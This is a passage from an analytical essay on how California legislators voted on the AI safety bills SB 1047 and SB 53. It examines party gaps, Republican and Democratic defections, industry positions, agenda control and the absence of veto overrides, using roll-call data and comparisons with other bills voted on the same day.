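Cervantes was home sick for one of her two missing votes, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists her among the 13 senators who voted for SB 53 in the Governmental Organization Committee, so the missing votes do not show reluctance. On a party-line vote in September, the four Democrats would have voted aye, unless one of them was the absent member, and Dahle would have voted no or not voted. None of the five is known to have changed position.

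### A narrower bill

The simplest explanation for the switches is that SB 53 required much less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and says the later amendments responded to opposition concerns. Those amendments dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also protected companies from liability for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

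SB 53 differed even more from SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, SB 1047 would have required companies that run large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the resources those customers were using. SB 53 has no such duty, which removed a reason for cloud providers to oppose it. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53 in most cases. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been above $10 million, at least ten times the maximum in SB 53.

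Members moved toward SB 53 and few moved away, as would be expected if the text mattered most. Of the 21 returning Assembly members who had not voted for SB 1047, 14 moved toward SB 53 and seven stayed where they were. The explanation also fits Becker. The returning Republican senators separately support it, because their votes seem to have changed with the text within a single year.

SB 53's narrower text doesn't explain why Gabriel and Ramos withheld their votes. A supporter of SB 1047 who found SB 53 too weak would usually still prefer it to no regulation. The narrower text also doesn't explain why Dixon and Sanchez voted aye while Davies, Patterson and Ta went only as far as NVR and Hoover and Wallis still voted no. They all voted on the same text, so they must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how much regulation they would accept.

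Some of the members who switched might have supported SB 53 without its final round of narrowing. Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Dixon voted for the bill in the privacy committee on 16 July, when the committee was adding outside audits. By then it already lacked SB 1047's shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models, which may have been enough to win their votes. But Irwin had also voted for SB 1047 in that committee before opposing it on the floor, so her July vote does not prove that she would have supported the July text in September.

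### Industry positions

Organizations' positions changed along with the text. The two committee analyses list the main ones.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project |
| Supporters | Advocacy groups, including the Future Society | Civil society, labor and AI safety groups; Anthropic |
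| Opposed | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Opposed unless amended | None named | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association |

Staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the 5 September amendments. The table may therefore overstate the opposition remaining at the floor vote a week later.

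Anthropic announced its endorsement of SB 53 on 8 September 2025, which gave members a reason to think that a company could operate under the law. The endorsement could have reassured Democrats who worried about harming a California industry, and it might have made a Republican who listens to business more willing to vote aye. It came almost eight weeks after Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Dixon had voted for the bill in committee, so it cannot explain those votes, though it may have helped keep their support. It could have mattered more for Valencia, Boerner, Nguyen and Quirk-Silva, who cast their first named votes on SB 53 on the floor four days after the announcement.

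One company's endorsement does not explain how Republicans as a group voted. Five new members and probably eight senators voted no after it.

The trade associations' positions are a better explanation for why some members went from no to NVR. An organization that moves from "oppose" to "oppose unless amended" still opposes the bill as written but signals that it could accept some version of it. A member who takes cues from business groups might then stop voting no without voting aye. That would fit Bains, Alanis, Davies, Patterson and Ta, as well as the four Republicans who did not vote on either bill.

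The trade groups' softer position would not explain why five members moved all the way to aye while the main trade groups still objected. It also does not explain the likely difference between the chambers. Republicans in the Senate and Assembly voted within a day of each other, and the same organizations held the same positions, yet almost half of the Assembly's Republicans did not vote and most Republican senators probably voted no. The softer position also resulted partly from the narrower text, so it is not a fully separate cause.

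### The governor's working group

Newsom's working group gave Wiener a way to revive the issue with the backing of the governor's own experts. When Wiener presented SB 53 to the Assembly privacy committee, he began by reminding members of the veto, according to CalMatters' transcript. The committee's September analysis describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. Wiener's office also said it would put companies' existing voluntary commitments into law so that they would all compete on equal terms.

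This should have moved Democrats more than Republicans. A Democrat who had doubts about SB 1047 could now vote for a bill that was based on advice a Democratic governor had asked for and that he was more likely to sign. Irwin, Petrie-Norris, Valencia, Boerner, Nguyen and Quirk-Silva all moved in the expected direction, and Becker probably did too.

These Democrats would probably have voted aye on an ordinary party bill, so their votes do not show that the report persuaded them. Every vote on the safety duties came after the report, so no roll call shows how members would have voted on the same text without it.

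The report explains Dixon's and Sanchez's changes less well, because they had no obvious reason to defer to a panel Newsom had convened. They might have found its arguments convincing, but then it is unclear why so few other Republicans did. The report also doesn't explain why Gabriel and Ramos, who had supported SB 1047 without it, withheld their votes on SB 53, which had its backing.

The working group may have influenced the votes on SB 53 more by narrowing the bill than by persuading members.

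### The dispute over federal preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove that provision. On 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan, in which it told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send certain funds.

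This is separate from SB 53's own preemption of city and county rules. SB 53 also allows for possible future federal rules on the same subject by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions.

Returning Republicans mostly moved away from opposition between SB 1047 and SB 53. Of the eight who had opposed SB 1047, four stopped voting no and two voted aye. None of the four who had not voted on SB 1047 voted no on SB 53. If the fight in Washington had divided California's legislators by party, Republicans should have become more opposed to a state law and Democrats more supportive. The Democrats' votes fit that pattern, as do the no votes of the five new Republicans in the Assembly.

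The dates also fit this explanation poorly. California's Republican senators voted unanimously for the early text of SB 53 on 28 May, within a week of the US House passing the ten-year ban. All three Republicans on Assembly Judiciary voted for it on 1 July, the day the US Senate removed the ban. Republican support weakened on 16 July, shortly after the threat of a ban receded and the safety duties were added to the bill.

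A member could have supported whistleblower protection in May and still wanted Washington to set safety rules, so the early votes do not rule out some influence. The Action Plan came out between the July committee vote and the September floor votes, when the first large group of Republicans voted no, and it might have encouraged some of them. Still, 99 US senators from both parties had just voted to remove the ban, so Republicans in Sacramento were getting mixed messages from their party in Washington.

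Of the four explanations, the narrower text accounts for the most switches and best fits the timing. The trade groups' softer stance may help explain why several Republicans moved only as far as "no vote recorded" (NVR). The working group's separate effect is hard to detect, and most of the Republicans who moved went in the opposite direction from what the federal preemption explanation would predict.

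## Measuring the party gap against other bills

Both SB 1047 and SB 53 divided the Assembly largely by party. From SB 1047 to SB 53, the party gap narrowed slightly under one common method of counting members who cast no vote and widened under another. Comparing each bill with others the same members voted on that day gives a more consistent result. Republicans opposed both bills less than they opposed most contested Democratic bills, and the difference was much larger for SB 53.

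### Three measures of division

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats voting aye minus the percentage of Republicans voting aye:

Party gap = 100 × (Democratic ayes ÷ Democrats counted − Republican ayes ÷ Republicans counted)

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats who voted aye minus the percentage of Republicans who did. It is 100 when every Democrat and no Republican votes aye, and zero when the parties support a bill equally. Each percentage can be based on only the legislators who voted aye or no, or on all of the party's legislators.

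Rice cohesion measures how united a single party was:

Rice cohesion = 100 × (difference between the party's ayes and noes) ÷ (ayes + noes)

A party that votes as one scores 100, and a party that splits evenly scores zero. NVRs do not enter the formula.

The third measure is whether a roll call is a party vote, meaning that most voting members of one party took the opposite side from most voting members of the other.

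| Assembly floor vote | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats (ayes–noes–NVR) | 46–7–9 | 55–0–5 |
| Republicans (ayes–noes–NVR) | 2–9–6 | 4–7–9 |
| Party gap, members who voted | 69 | 64 |
| Party gap, all members | 62 | 72 |
| Democratic cohesion | 74 | 100 |
| Republican cohesion | 64 | 27 |
| Party vote? | Yes | Yes |

On SB 1047, 46 of the 53 Democrats who voted were in favor (86.8 percent), as were two of the 11 Republicans who voted (18.2 percent), a gap of 68.6 percentage points. As a share of all 62 Democrats and 17 Republicans, including those who did not vote, the figures are 74.2 and 11.8 percent, a gap of 62.4 points.

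Both bills pass the party-vote test, but SB 53 passes only because the test counts only members who voted. Nine of the 17 Republicans, a bare majority of the caucus, voted against SB 1047, while seven of 20 voted against SB 53. Neither bill passes a stricter version of the test, which requires 90 percent of one party's voting members to oppose 90 percent of the other's.

The cohesion scores show that Democrats were more united on SB 53 than before, while the Republicans who voted were more divided. The Republican score of 27 covers only 11 of the party's 20 members.

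In the Senate, the gap on the final text of SB 1047 was 82 points among all members. The gap on SB 53's concurrence vote, which isn't broken down by member, was 97 points if the vote followed party lines. On the early text of SB 53 in May 2025, the gap was minus 10 points.

### Why the gap both narrows and widens

Support for the second bill was higher in both parties, but which party's support rose more depends on whether members who didn't vote are counted. Among members who voted, Democratic support rose by 13 points and Republican support by 18, so the gap between the parties narrowed by 5 points. Among all members, Democratic support rose by 17 points and Republican support by 8, so the gap widened by 9 points.

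Neither change is large. If one Republican had switched from no to aye on SB 53, the first figure would have moved by nine points, almost twice the actual change. Republicans cast 22 votes on the two bills, including six ayes. If those six ayes had fallen at random among the 22 votes, SB 53 would have received four or more about a third of the time.

Each method also rests on a doubtful assumption. Leaving out the NVRs means assuming that abstainers would have split the same way as their party colleagues who voted. On SB 53, about three of the nine Republican abstainers would then have voted aye and six no. But members who decline to vote probably differ from those who vote.

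Counting every NVR as a failure to support the bill can be misleading because it treats absent supporters the same as opponents who chose not to vote. According to the California State Assembly's journal for 12 September 2025, which also covers the votes after midnight, all 20 Republicans voted against AB 1071, a criminal procedure bill. Yet its gap among all members was only 70 points, slightly smaller than SB 53's, because 17 Democrats did not vote on it.

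The same method gives a 15-point gap on AB 1043, a bill on age checks for online services that passed 77–0. The gap arises because every Democrat voted aye and three Republicans did not vote. One of the three, Joe Patterson, had recused himself, and in a letter printed in the journal he cited a potential conflict of interest.

SB 295, the bill on pricing algorithms that failed that night, is an extreme case. Among Democrats, 13 voted yes, 5 voted no and 42 did not vote. Among Republicans, none voted yes, 19 voted no and one did not vote. The gap in support was 72 points among members who voted and 22 points among all members. No single number describes that vote well, and a party gap for any California bill needs a note on how it counts abstentions.

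### How much Republican support could there have been?

One way to avoid guessing what abstaining Republicans thought is to calculate the lowest possible support for the bill, by assuming that none of them favored it, and the highest, by assuming that all of them did.

| Republicans in the Assembly | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted aye | 2 of 17 | 4 of 20 |
| Voted aye or did not vote | 8 of 17 | 13 of 20 |
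| Possible support | 12% to 47% | 20% to 65% |

The ranges overlap between 20 and 47 percent, so the votes alone cannot prove that Republican support rose. If two of the six who abstained on SB 1047 privately favored it, and none of the nine who abstained on SB 53 favored that bill, support would have fallen from 24 percent to 20 percent.

That combination is possible but somewhat contrived. If the same share of abstainers favored each bill, support rose by eight to 18 points, depending on that share. Support could have stayed flat or fallen only if the stricter bill was more popular among the Republicans who sat it out than the milder bill was among those who sat that one out. The ranges leave the question open, but a rise is more likely than a fall.

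The party gap is even less certain, because Democrats abstained too. Depending on the views of the abstainers in both parties, the gap could have been anywhere from 27 to 77 points on SB 1047 and from 27 to 80 on SB 53. These ranges are nearly identical, so any claim that the partisan divide on AI safety grew or shrank between the two votes relies on an assumption about legislators who did not vote.

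### The gap among returning members

The party gap appeared to widen partly because some seats had changed hands. The 55 members who were in the Assembly for both votes can be compared directly.

| Party gap | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in office, members who voted | 69 | 64 |
| Everyone in office, all members | 62 | 72 |
| Returning members who voted | 89 | 50 |
| All returning members | 79 | 72 |

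Among returning members, the gap narrowed by both methods. None of the 12 returning Republicans voted for SB 1047, but two voted for SB 53, a rise of about 17 percentage points. Support among the 43 returning Democrats rose by about 9 points, from 34 ayes to 38.

The figure of 50 is not very reliable because only four returning Republicans voted on SB 53, and they split 2–2. The fall from 79 to 72 is more reliable because it is based on all 55 members, although it counts abstentions as a lack of support.

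The party gap narrowed somewhat among Assembly members who stayed, but turnover widened it for the Assembly as a whole. New Democrats supported SB 53 more solidly than departing Democrats had supported SB 1047, while new Republicans supported SB 53 less solidly than departing Republicans had supported SB 1047.

The possible range of support among returning Republicans also shifted upward, from 0–33 percent on SB 1047 to 17–83 percent on SB 53. The ranges overlap only because so many of these members abstained on SB 53.

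### Other votes on the day of SB 53

A gap of 64 or 72 points is hard to interpret without a normal gap to compare it to. The Assembly's votes on 12 September 2025 ranged from SB 63, Wiener's transit tax, which every Republican opposed, to SB 80, a fusion energy bill that all 80 members supported.

At least 36 other bills met the party-vote test between that afternoon and the recess at 2:51 a.m. The table groups them by the number of Republicans who voted no.

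| Republican noes (out of 20) | Number of bills |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8 |
| 18 or 19 | 12 |
| 15 to 17 | 7 |
| 10 to 13 | 5 |
| 6 to 9 | 4 |

On average, Republicans cast about 1 aye and 16 noes on these bills, with 3 votes missing. On SB 53 they cast 4 ayes and 7 noes, with 9 votes missing. That is less than half the usual number of noes and more than three times the usual number of missing votes.

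SB 53 belongs with the four bills in the bottom row:

| Bill | Republicans (ayes–noes–NVR) |
|---|---|
| AB 1390, school governance | 3–6–11 |
| AB 56, social media platforms | 1–7–12 |
| **SB 53, frontier AI** | **4–7–9** |
| SB 294, employment | 7–8–5 |
| SB 703, employment | 7–9–4 |

Only AB 1390 received fewer Republican no votes than SB 53, and only SB 294 and SB 703, both employment bills, received more Republican aye votes. Those two were also the only bills on which Republicans were less cohesive than on SB 53. Of the 36 bills, 25 met the 90 percent version of the party-vote test, which SB 53 missed by a wide margin.

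These 36 bills were chosen for comparison because they all divided the parties. Dozens of other measures passed that day without a no vote. SB 53 was more partisan than most Assembly bills but much less partisan than most bills that divided the parties.

No Democrat voted against SB 53, which was typical, since 26 of the other 36 bills also had no Democratic votes against them. Democrats were less united on some bills, with a cohesion of 64 on SB 274, the license plate reader bill, and 44 on SB 295, both lower than on SB 1047.

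### Other votes on the day of SB 1047

The California State Assembly's journal for 28 August 2024 allows similar comparisons. The table compares SB 1047 with four Senate bills that the Assembly passed before its lunch break.

| Bill | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, members who voted | Gap, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1193, aviation | 59–0–3 | 0–11–6 | 100 | 95 |
| SB 1216, transportation | 54–1–7 | 0–17–0 | 98 | 87 |
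| SB 1072, local government | 56–0–6 | 3–13–1 | 81 | 73 |
| **SB 1047, frontier AI** | **46–7–9** | **2–9–6** | **69** | **62** |
| SB 918, social media platforms | 58–0–4 | 17–0–0 | 0 | −6 |

SB 1047 had a smaller party gap than the three other contested bills by both methods, partly because fewer Republicans voted no and seven Democrats did. Of the 36 bills from September 2025, only SB 274 drew more than seven Democratic no votes.

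Six missing Republican votes were not exceptional. The aviation bill had six as well, though only Phillip Chen and Tom Lackey abstained on both.

The ten party-line bills used earlier to judge individual members give a broader benchmark for that day.

| Share of all Republicans voting no | Day of SB 1047 | Day of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Average on other party votes | 74% | 80% |
| The AI bill | 53% | 35% |
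| Difference | −21 points | −45 points |

By this comparison, Republican opposition softened considerably. It was already below normal on SB 1047 and was even further below normal on SB 53, even though Republicans voted no slightly more often on other contested bills that day. The comparison counts only no votes, so it does not depend on guessing what abstainers thought.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 2024 average comes from ten bills and the 2025 average from 36, and the two sets cover different subjects. A few especially divisive bills could raise either average. Second, a drop in no votes does not necessarily mean a rise in support.

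### Is it about catastrophic risk or about technology companies?

The party gap on SB 53 should be similar to the gap on other technology bills if Republicans object to regulating technology companies in general, and larger if they object to the idea of catastrophic AI risk in particular. The Assembly voted on at least eight other bills involving technology in the same sitting as SB 53.

| Bill | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, members who voted |
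|---|---|---|---|
| SB 11, AI technology | 60–0–0 | 19–0–1 | 0 |
| AB 1043, age checks for online services | 60–0–0 | 17–0–3 | 0 |
| **SB 53, frontier AI** | **55–0–5** | **4–7–9** | **64** |
| SB 295, pricing algorithms | 13–5–42 | 0–19–1 | 72 |
| AB 45, health privacy | 58–0–2 | 3–12–5 | 80 |
| SB 274, license plate readers | 41–9–10 | 0–20–0 | 82 |
| AB 56, social media platforms | 58–0–2 | 1–7–12 | 88 |
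| SB 57, data centers and electricity | 56–0–4 | 1–18–1 | 95 |
| AB 325, pricing algorithms | 54–0–6 | 0–18–2 | 100 |

The party divide seems to depend more on what a bill does and to whom than on whether it involves AI. Nineteen Republicans voted for SB 11, an AI bill that changed the state's business, civil, evidence and penal codes. AB 1043, which put new duties on technology companies, passed without a no vote. But Republicans voted almost as a bloc against both bills on pricing algorithms, even though those bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

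The 2024 votes support the same conclusion. All 17 Republicans supported SB 918, the bill on social media platforms, a few hours before most of the Republicans who voted on SB 1047 opposed it. Eight voted against AB 2655, the bill on deceptive AI-generated election content. Nearly as many Republicans opposed that bill as opposed SB 1047, though it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

AB 56 is the closest match to SB 53. Both passed 59–7 with 14 members not voting, and most Republicans did not vote on either bill. The coalitions differed, though, because Greg Wallis, the only Republican to vote for AB 56, voted against SB 53.

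| Republican votes on AB 56 and SB 53 | Members |
|---|---|
| No on both | DeMaio, Ellis, Macedo, Tangipa |
| NVR on both | Alanis, Castillo, Chen, Davies, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey, Ta |
| No, then aye | Jeff Gonzalez, Johnson |
| NVR, then aye | Dixon, Sanchez |
| NVR, then no | Hadwick, Hoover |
| No, then NVR | Joe Patterson |
| Aye, then no | Wallis |

Twelve of the 20 Republicans took the same position on SB 53 and the social media bill. The four who opposed both were all new members, and may consistently dislike this kind of regulation. No Republican voted for both bills. The four who backed SB 53 had either opposed the social media bill or not voted on it.

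The eight who abstained twice are harder to interpret. They may have had mixed feelings about regulating technology companies, but Republicans also abstained in large numbers on AB 1390, a bill about school boards. Chen, Flora, Lackey, Leticia Castillo and Tri Ta did not vote on any of the three bills. These five, at least, may usually abstain on bills they mildly dislike, whatever the subject.

Nor do the votes suggest that Republicans were reacting mainly to Wiener. They voted on four of his bills in that sitting:

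| Wiener's bill | Republicans (ayes–noes–NVR) |
|---|---|
| SB 378, cannabis | 16–0–4 |
| SB 53, frontier AI | 4–7–9 |
| SB 59, vital records | 1–16–3 |
| SB 63, transit tax | 0–20–0 |

The same Republicans gave him almost every vote on one bill and none on another. SB 53 fell between the two.

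## What votes in a Democratic supermajority can and cannot show

Assembly Republicans seem to have judged Wiener's bills individually, but legislators can have good reasons to vote against their own view of a bill. California legislators have several such reasons, because one party chooses which bills get a vote and the other cannot defeat them.

### The bills that reach the floor

In 1993 the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins compared the majority party in the US House of Representatives to a cartel. Its members pool their control of the agenda and use it to keep bills that most of them dislike from coming to a vote. Shor and Kistner (2023), in *Comparing Leviathans*, looked for this kind of control in all 50 state legislatures between 2011 and 2023, using 687,415 floor votes. They sorted each vote into one of four outcomes:

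| | Measure passes | Measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the majority party supports it | Success | Disappointment |
| Most of the majority party opposes it | Roll | Block |

Under Democratic majorities, about 95 percent of floor votes were successes and 0.4 percent were rolls. Under Republican majorities, 1.6 percent were rolls, four times the Democratic rate. The median bill died without a vote.

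All 21 roll calls on SB 1047 and SB 53 succeeded, as nearly all votes do under Democratic majorities, so passage alone is weak evidence of enthusiasm. A bigger problem is that committees may stop proposals that would split Democrats, which would make the party look more united in floor votes than it is. Similarly, SB 53's compulsory audits never reached a floor vote that could have shown how many Democrats opposed them.

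Party members could also vote together because they agree with each other. To separate the two explanations, *Party Power or Preferences* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins 2010) studied two states where the rules on agenda control changed. According to Shor and Kistner's summary, rolls became more common when the rules guaranteed bills a vote in committee and then on the floor. But the majority still won most of the time without agenda control, according to Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a set of anonymous graduate student notes on the article. So committee gatekeeping probably explains only part of the Democrats' unity on SB 53.

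The minority can also try to influence the agenda, but it has little success. On the afternoon of the SB 53 vote, Republican Carl DeMaio moved to shelve AB 1207 by placing it on the inactive file. The motion failed 19–53, according to the California State Assembly's journal, with three Democrats voting for it and two Republicans against.

According to Shor and Kistner, the California Assembly votes on bills in the order they leave committee, which would limit what leaders can do on the floor. But there are ways around this, such as the rule suspension that let SB 53 have its second and third readings on the same day.

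SB 1047 reached the Assembly floor, where 16 of the 62 Democrats did not vote for it. The cartel theory predicts that a majority party will block bills most of its members oppose. Most Democrats supported SB 1047, so its reaching the floor does not contradict the theory. But the bill is more informative than the usual Democratic bill because the recorded vote shows the disagreement among Democrats.

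### Votes that cannot change the result

The Assembly had 60 Democrats and SB 53 needed 41 votes, so the bill could have lost 19 Democrats and still passed without a Republican. Republicans knew this when they voted. A Republican could vote no to please voters or business groups, vote aye in return for help on another bill, or not vote at all, without changing the result.

Roll calls cannot show whether members traded their votes, and there is no evidence that any did on either bill. They do show how easily members can change their records. On the same day as the SB 53 vote, Leticia Castillo and Heather Hadwick voted no on AB 149, a budget bill, and then had the clerk change their votes to "Not Voting". The bill had 61 ayes, so the change affected only how the two Republicans appeared in the journal. DeMaio has no recorded vote on his own motion to shelve AB 1207, although he presumably supported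 it.

Members might also vote more sincerely when they cannot affect the result, because they have no need to accept a flawed bill as the best one available or to oppose a tolerable one as a bargaining tactic. Republican votes on SB 53 may therefore reflect the members' honest opinions, but they are not evidence of how the same members would vote if the bill's passage depended on them.

There is some direct evidence that control of a chamber changes how its members vote. In *Crossing Over*, Napolio and Grose studied a legislature in which nearly a tenth of the members died within one session, and found that majority control of the floor affected both the agenda and legislators' choices. California's Republicans might therefore treat an AI safety bill differently if they were responsible for passing or rejecting it.

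### Deference among Democrats

Democrats can also vote against their own views, usually by voting aye. Some defer to a bill's author or to the leadership, and Jasmeet Bains's brief loss of a committee assignment gave them a reason to. Because Democrats vote aye so often, an aye is little evidence of a member's views, and a missing aye is stronger evidence.

At the average rates CalMatters found, three or four of 62 Democrats would withhold an aye on a typical bill. On SB 1047, 16 did, or 14 without the two members who were home sick, which is about four times the average. On SB 53, five of 60 Democrats withheld an aye, close to the three or so that the same rates would produce. The averages include committee votes and many uncontroversial bills, so more Democrats would be expected to withhold ayes on a disputed bill.

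Members of the majority can also vote for a bill they don't support and leave the decision to the governor. The political scientist Thad Kousser told CalMatters that legislators are "happy to let the governor be the naysayer" because it saves them from voting against a bill. Some of the Democrats who voted for SB 1047 may have done this, but the vote can't show how many. If so, the bill had less support than its 48 ayes suggest. The tactic would have been riskier on SB 53, because the governor was more likely to sign a bill that drew on the work of his own experts.

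The 14 Democratic state legislators who withheld their votes from SB 1047 could have gone along with most of their party but didn't, so their dissent is stronger evidence that they doubted the bill than their colleagues' aye votes are that those colleagues believed in it.

### The veto override that nobody tried

Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough in the Senate but not in the Assembly.

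| Chamber | Ayes on SB 1047 | Needed to override | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 48 | 54 | 62 |
| Senate | 30 | 27 | 31 |

The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, even though Democrats held eight more seats than that threshold. If every member who voted aye had also voted to override, six of the other 16 Democrats would have been enough. The two who were out sick might have brought the total to 50.

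The bill needed only 41 votes on 28 August, not the 54 required to override a veto, and its supporters had no reason to look for more once they had 41. The tally therefore cannot show whether an override would have succeeded. Supporters might have found more votes if they had needed them, but some of the 48 members who voted yes might have been unwilling to defy a governor of their own party.

There is no record of an attempt to override the veto of SB 1047. LegiScan's history of the bill, as it stood in October 2024, ends on the day of the veto with "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

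The six missing votes are probably not why the legislature didn't override the veto of SB 1047. According to CalMatters, 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both chambers with more than two thirds of the vote. The legislature did not override those vetoes either. One of the 170 was another Wiener bill, which would have licensed the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers and had passed the Assembly 70–0 and the Senate 38–2. Wiener called that veto "a really, deeply bad veto" but did not ask for an override, and he told CalMatters that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen".

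California's legislature last overrode vetoes of whole bills in July 1979, according to Micheli (2024) in *Data on California Veto Overrides*. It did so twice within 11 days, on bills about back pay for state employees and insurance sales by bank holding companies. It last overrode the veto of a single budget item in February 1980. The journalist Dayen (2023) counted more than 8,700 vetoes since then without an override, including those issued after Democrats won their two-thirds majority in 2012.

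Failed override attempts are also rare, but the legislature has made some since 1979, contrary to what CalMatters wrote. In 1994 the Senate voted 27–12, with the minimum number of votes required, to override Governor Pete Wilson's veto of a bill on deporting prisoners, but the Assembly declined to override it. The Los Angeles Times' *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails* describes that attempt and also mentions a Senate vote to override in 1984. In January 2012 Republicans tried to override the veto of SB 356, a bill meant to help keep state parks open (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto*, 2012), but lost 13–22 (OneVoter, *Blakeslee attempts veto override*, 2012).

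Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at three California universities, told CalMatters that legislators are reluctant to override vetoes out of both loyalty and self-protection. After an override, a governor may veto more bills, especially those by members who voted for it. The lack of an override is therefore weak evidence of what legislators thought of SB 1047.

### What ideology scores can add

Political scientists try to avoid the problems with single votes by using thousands of votes to place each legislator on a left–right line. Members who usually vote together end up close to each other, and each member's position is called an ideal point.

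Different states vote on different bills, so legislators' scores are not directly comparable across states. In *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures*, Shor and McCarty (2011) put all the states' roll calls on one scale by using a survey that asks legislative candidates in every state about their positions. In slides from 2021, they reported that the project covered 26,857 legislators and defined polarization as the distance between the two parties' medians in a chamber.

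By this measure, California is extremely polarized. Charts in the appendix to Shor and McCarty's *Two Decades of Polarization in American State Legislatures* (2022) show the Democratic median moving from about −1.3 in 1996 to −1.7 in 2020, where lower numbers are further left, and the Republican median moving from about 1.1 to 1.3. The gap between the parties grew from about 2.4 to 3.0, and Democrats accounted for roughly two thirds of the growth. CalMatters' *California not alone in having polarized politics* (2023) reported that only Colorado was more polarized in 2020.

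A party-line vote on SB 53 would therefore have been unremarkable. The scores are less helpful for judging how much the parties agree, because of how the method treats lopsided votes. Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007) used an early version of it in *A Bridge to Somewhere* and left out roll calls where the losing side had less than 3 percent of the vote. A nearly unanimous vote cannot show which legislators are further left than others.

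Under that rule, the Senate's 37–0 vote on the early text of SB 53 would not count. Its 32–1 vote on SB 1047 would barely qualify, since one vote in 33 is 3.03 percent. The final votes on both bills would count easily. The scores therefore reflect how members split when they disagree and omit most of the votes on which they agree.

Scoring methods of this kind also normally miss abstentions, because they use only ayes and noes and treat "no vote recorded" (NVR) as missing data. On SB 53, that would remove nine of the 20 Republicans. It would also hide most Democratic dissent in California, because Democrats who do not support a bill usually abstain.

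A legislator's place on a single left–right line is a very good guide to most votes. In California, it classified 93.7 percent of votes correctly from 1993 to 2004, compared with 89.8 percent in the US House. The California result represents 76.3 percent fewer errors than a simpler guess would have made. If that guess was the usual one, that everyone votes with the winning side, it would have been wrong about 27 percent of the time.

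Ideology scores are a weaker guide to differences within a party than to differences between parties. In Shor and McCarty's appendix, scores based on votes correlate at 0.77 with scores based only on the candidate survey, but within each party the correlation falls to 0.39 for Democrats and 0.33 for Republicans. Much of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the parties, which party labels already show. Using the scores to explain why Diane Dixon and Greg Wallis, both Republicans, voted differently on SB 53 would rely on the less reliable comparison within a party.

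Ideology alone does not explain the Republicans' votes. If it did, the Republicans closest to the Democrats should have been the first to vote with them. But Wallis, who sometimes voted with Democrats on other bills, opposed both AI bills, while Dixon and Kate Sanchez, who rarely crossed party lines, supported SB 53.

Remmel and Mondak (2020), in *Three Validation Tests of the Shor–McCarty State Legislator Ideology Data*, found strong evidence that the scores are valid measures of ideology. They also cautioned that building such scores from votes does not guarantee their validity, and that the majority can shape them through its choice of bills (agenda control).

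### Has AI safety become a Democratic issue?

One argument that AI safety was becoming a partisan issue rests on the votes of new legislators. All 17 new Assembly Democrats voted for SB 53, and five of the eight new Republicans voted against it. None of them had an earlier position to defend, so a partisan split might be expected to appear among them first. By then AI safety was associated with a Democratic author and, after the working group's report, with a Democratic governor.

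SB 53's content strengthens the argument, because the bill was so much weaker than SB 1047 that it should have attracted many more Republicans if they had objected mainly to the earlier bill's strictest provisions. Four of the 20 Assembly Republicans voted for it, and probably no Senate Republicans did. Democratic opposition disappeared, although the main trade associations still wanted changes. Members of both parties voted more closely along party lines on SB 53 than on SB 1047.

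The main evidence against the view that the issue is becoming partisan is how returning Republicans voted. Partisanship should have made their opposition firmer, but most of those who voted no on SB 1047 did not vote no on SB 53. Republicans also opposed SB 53 much less than most contested bills that day. Four of the five new members who voted no had also opposed the social media bill, so their votes may have had little to do with AI safety. Democrats vote together so often that their unity needs no special explanation.

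Partisan coding may have begun, but these votes are not good evidence that it had gone far by September 2025.

### Ordinary opposition to regulation

A simpler explanation is that Republicans disliked new duties on companies, especially heavier ones. Every Republican senator voted for whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing. Assembly Republicans split three ways on the disclosure law, and most of those who voted on SB 1047 opposed it. Republican opposition tracked the burden on developers quite closely, and this explanation doesn't require either party to have changed its view of AI.

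This view also explains why Republicans solidly opposed the two bills on pricing algorithms, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It is consistent with the trade associations' softer stance on SB 53 too, since several Republicans softened their positions in the same way.

"Opposition to regulation" is too broad a description, though, because Republicans supported some bills that put duties on technology companies, such as the one on age checks. The purpose of a rule evidently mattered to them. Dixon and Sanchez also don't fit this explanation well, but they are only two people. Ordinary opposition to regulation still explains more of the Republican totals than partisan coding does, and it requires fewer assumptions.

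### A quarrel among Democrats

Republican votes did not decide the fate of either bill. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and a Democratic senator narrowed SB 53 until the governor would sign it. Disagreements among Democrats mainly explain why California has a disclosure law instead of SB 1047's stricter rules.

Democratic dissent on SB 1047 was unusually high. Some of the Democrats who dissented backed other AI legislation, so they probably objected to this bill rather than to regulating AI in general. If some Democrats voted aye because they expected a veto, the party was more divided than the recorded vote shows.

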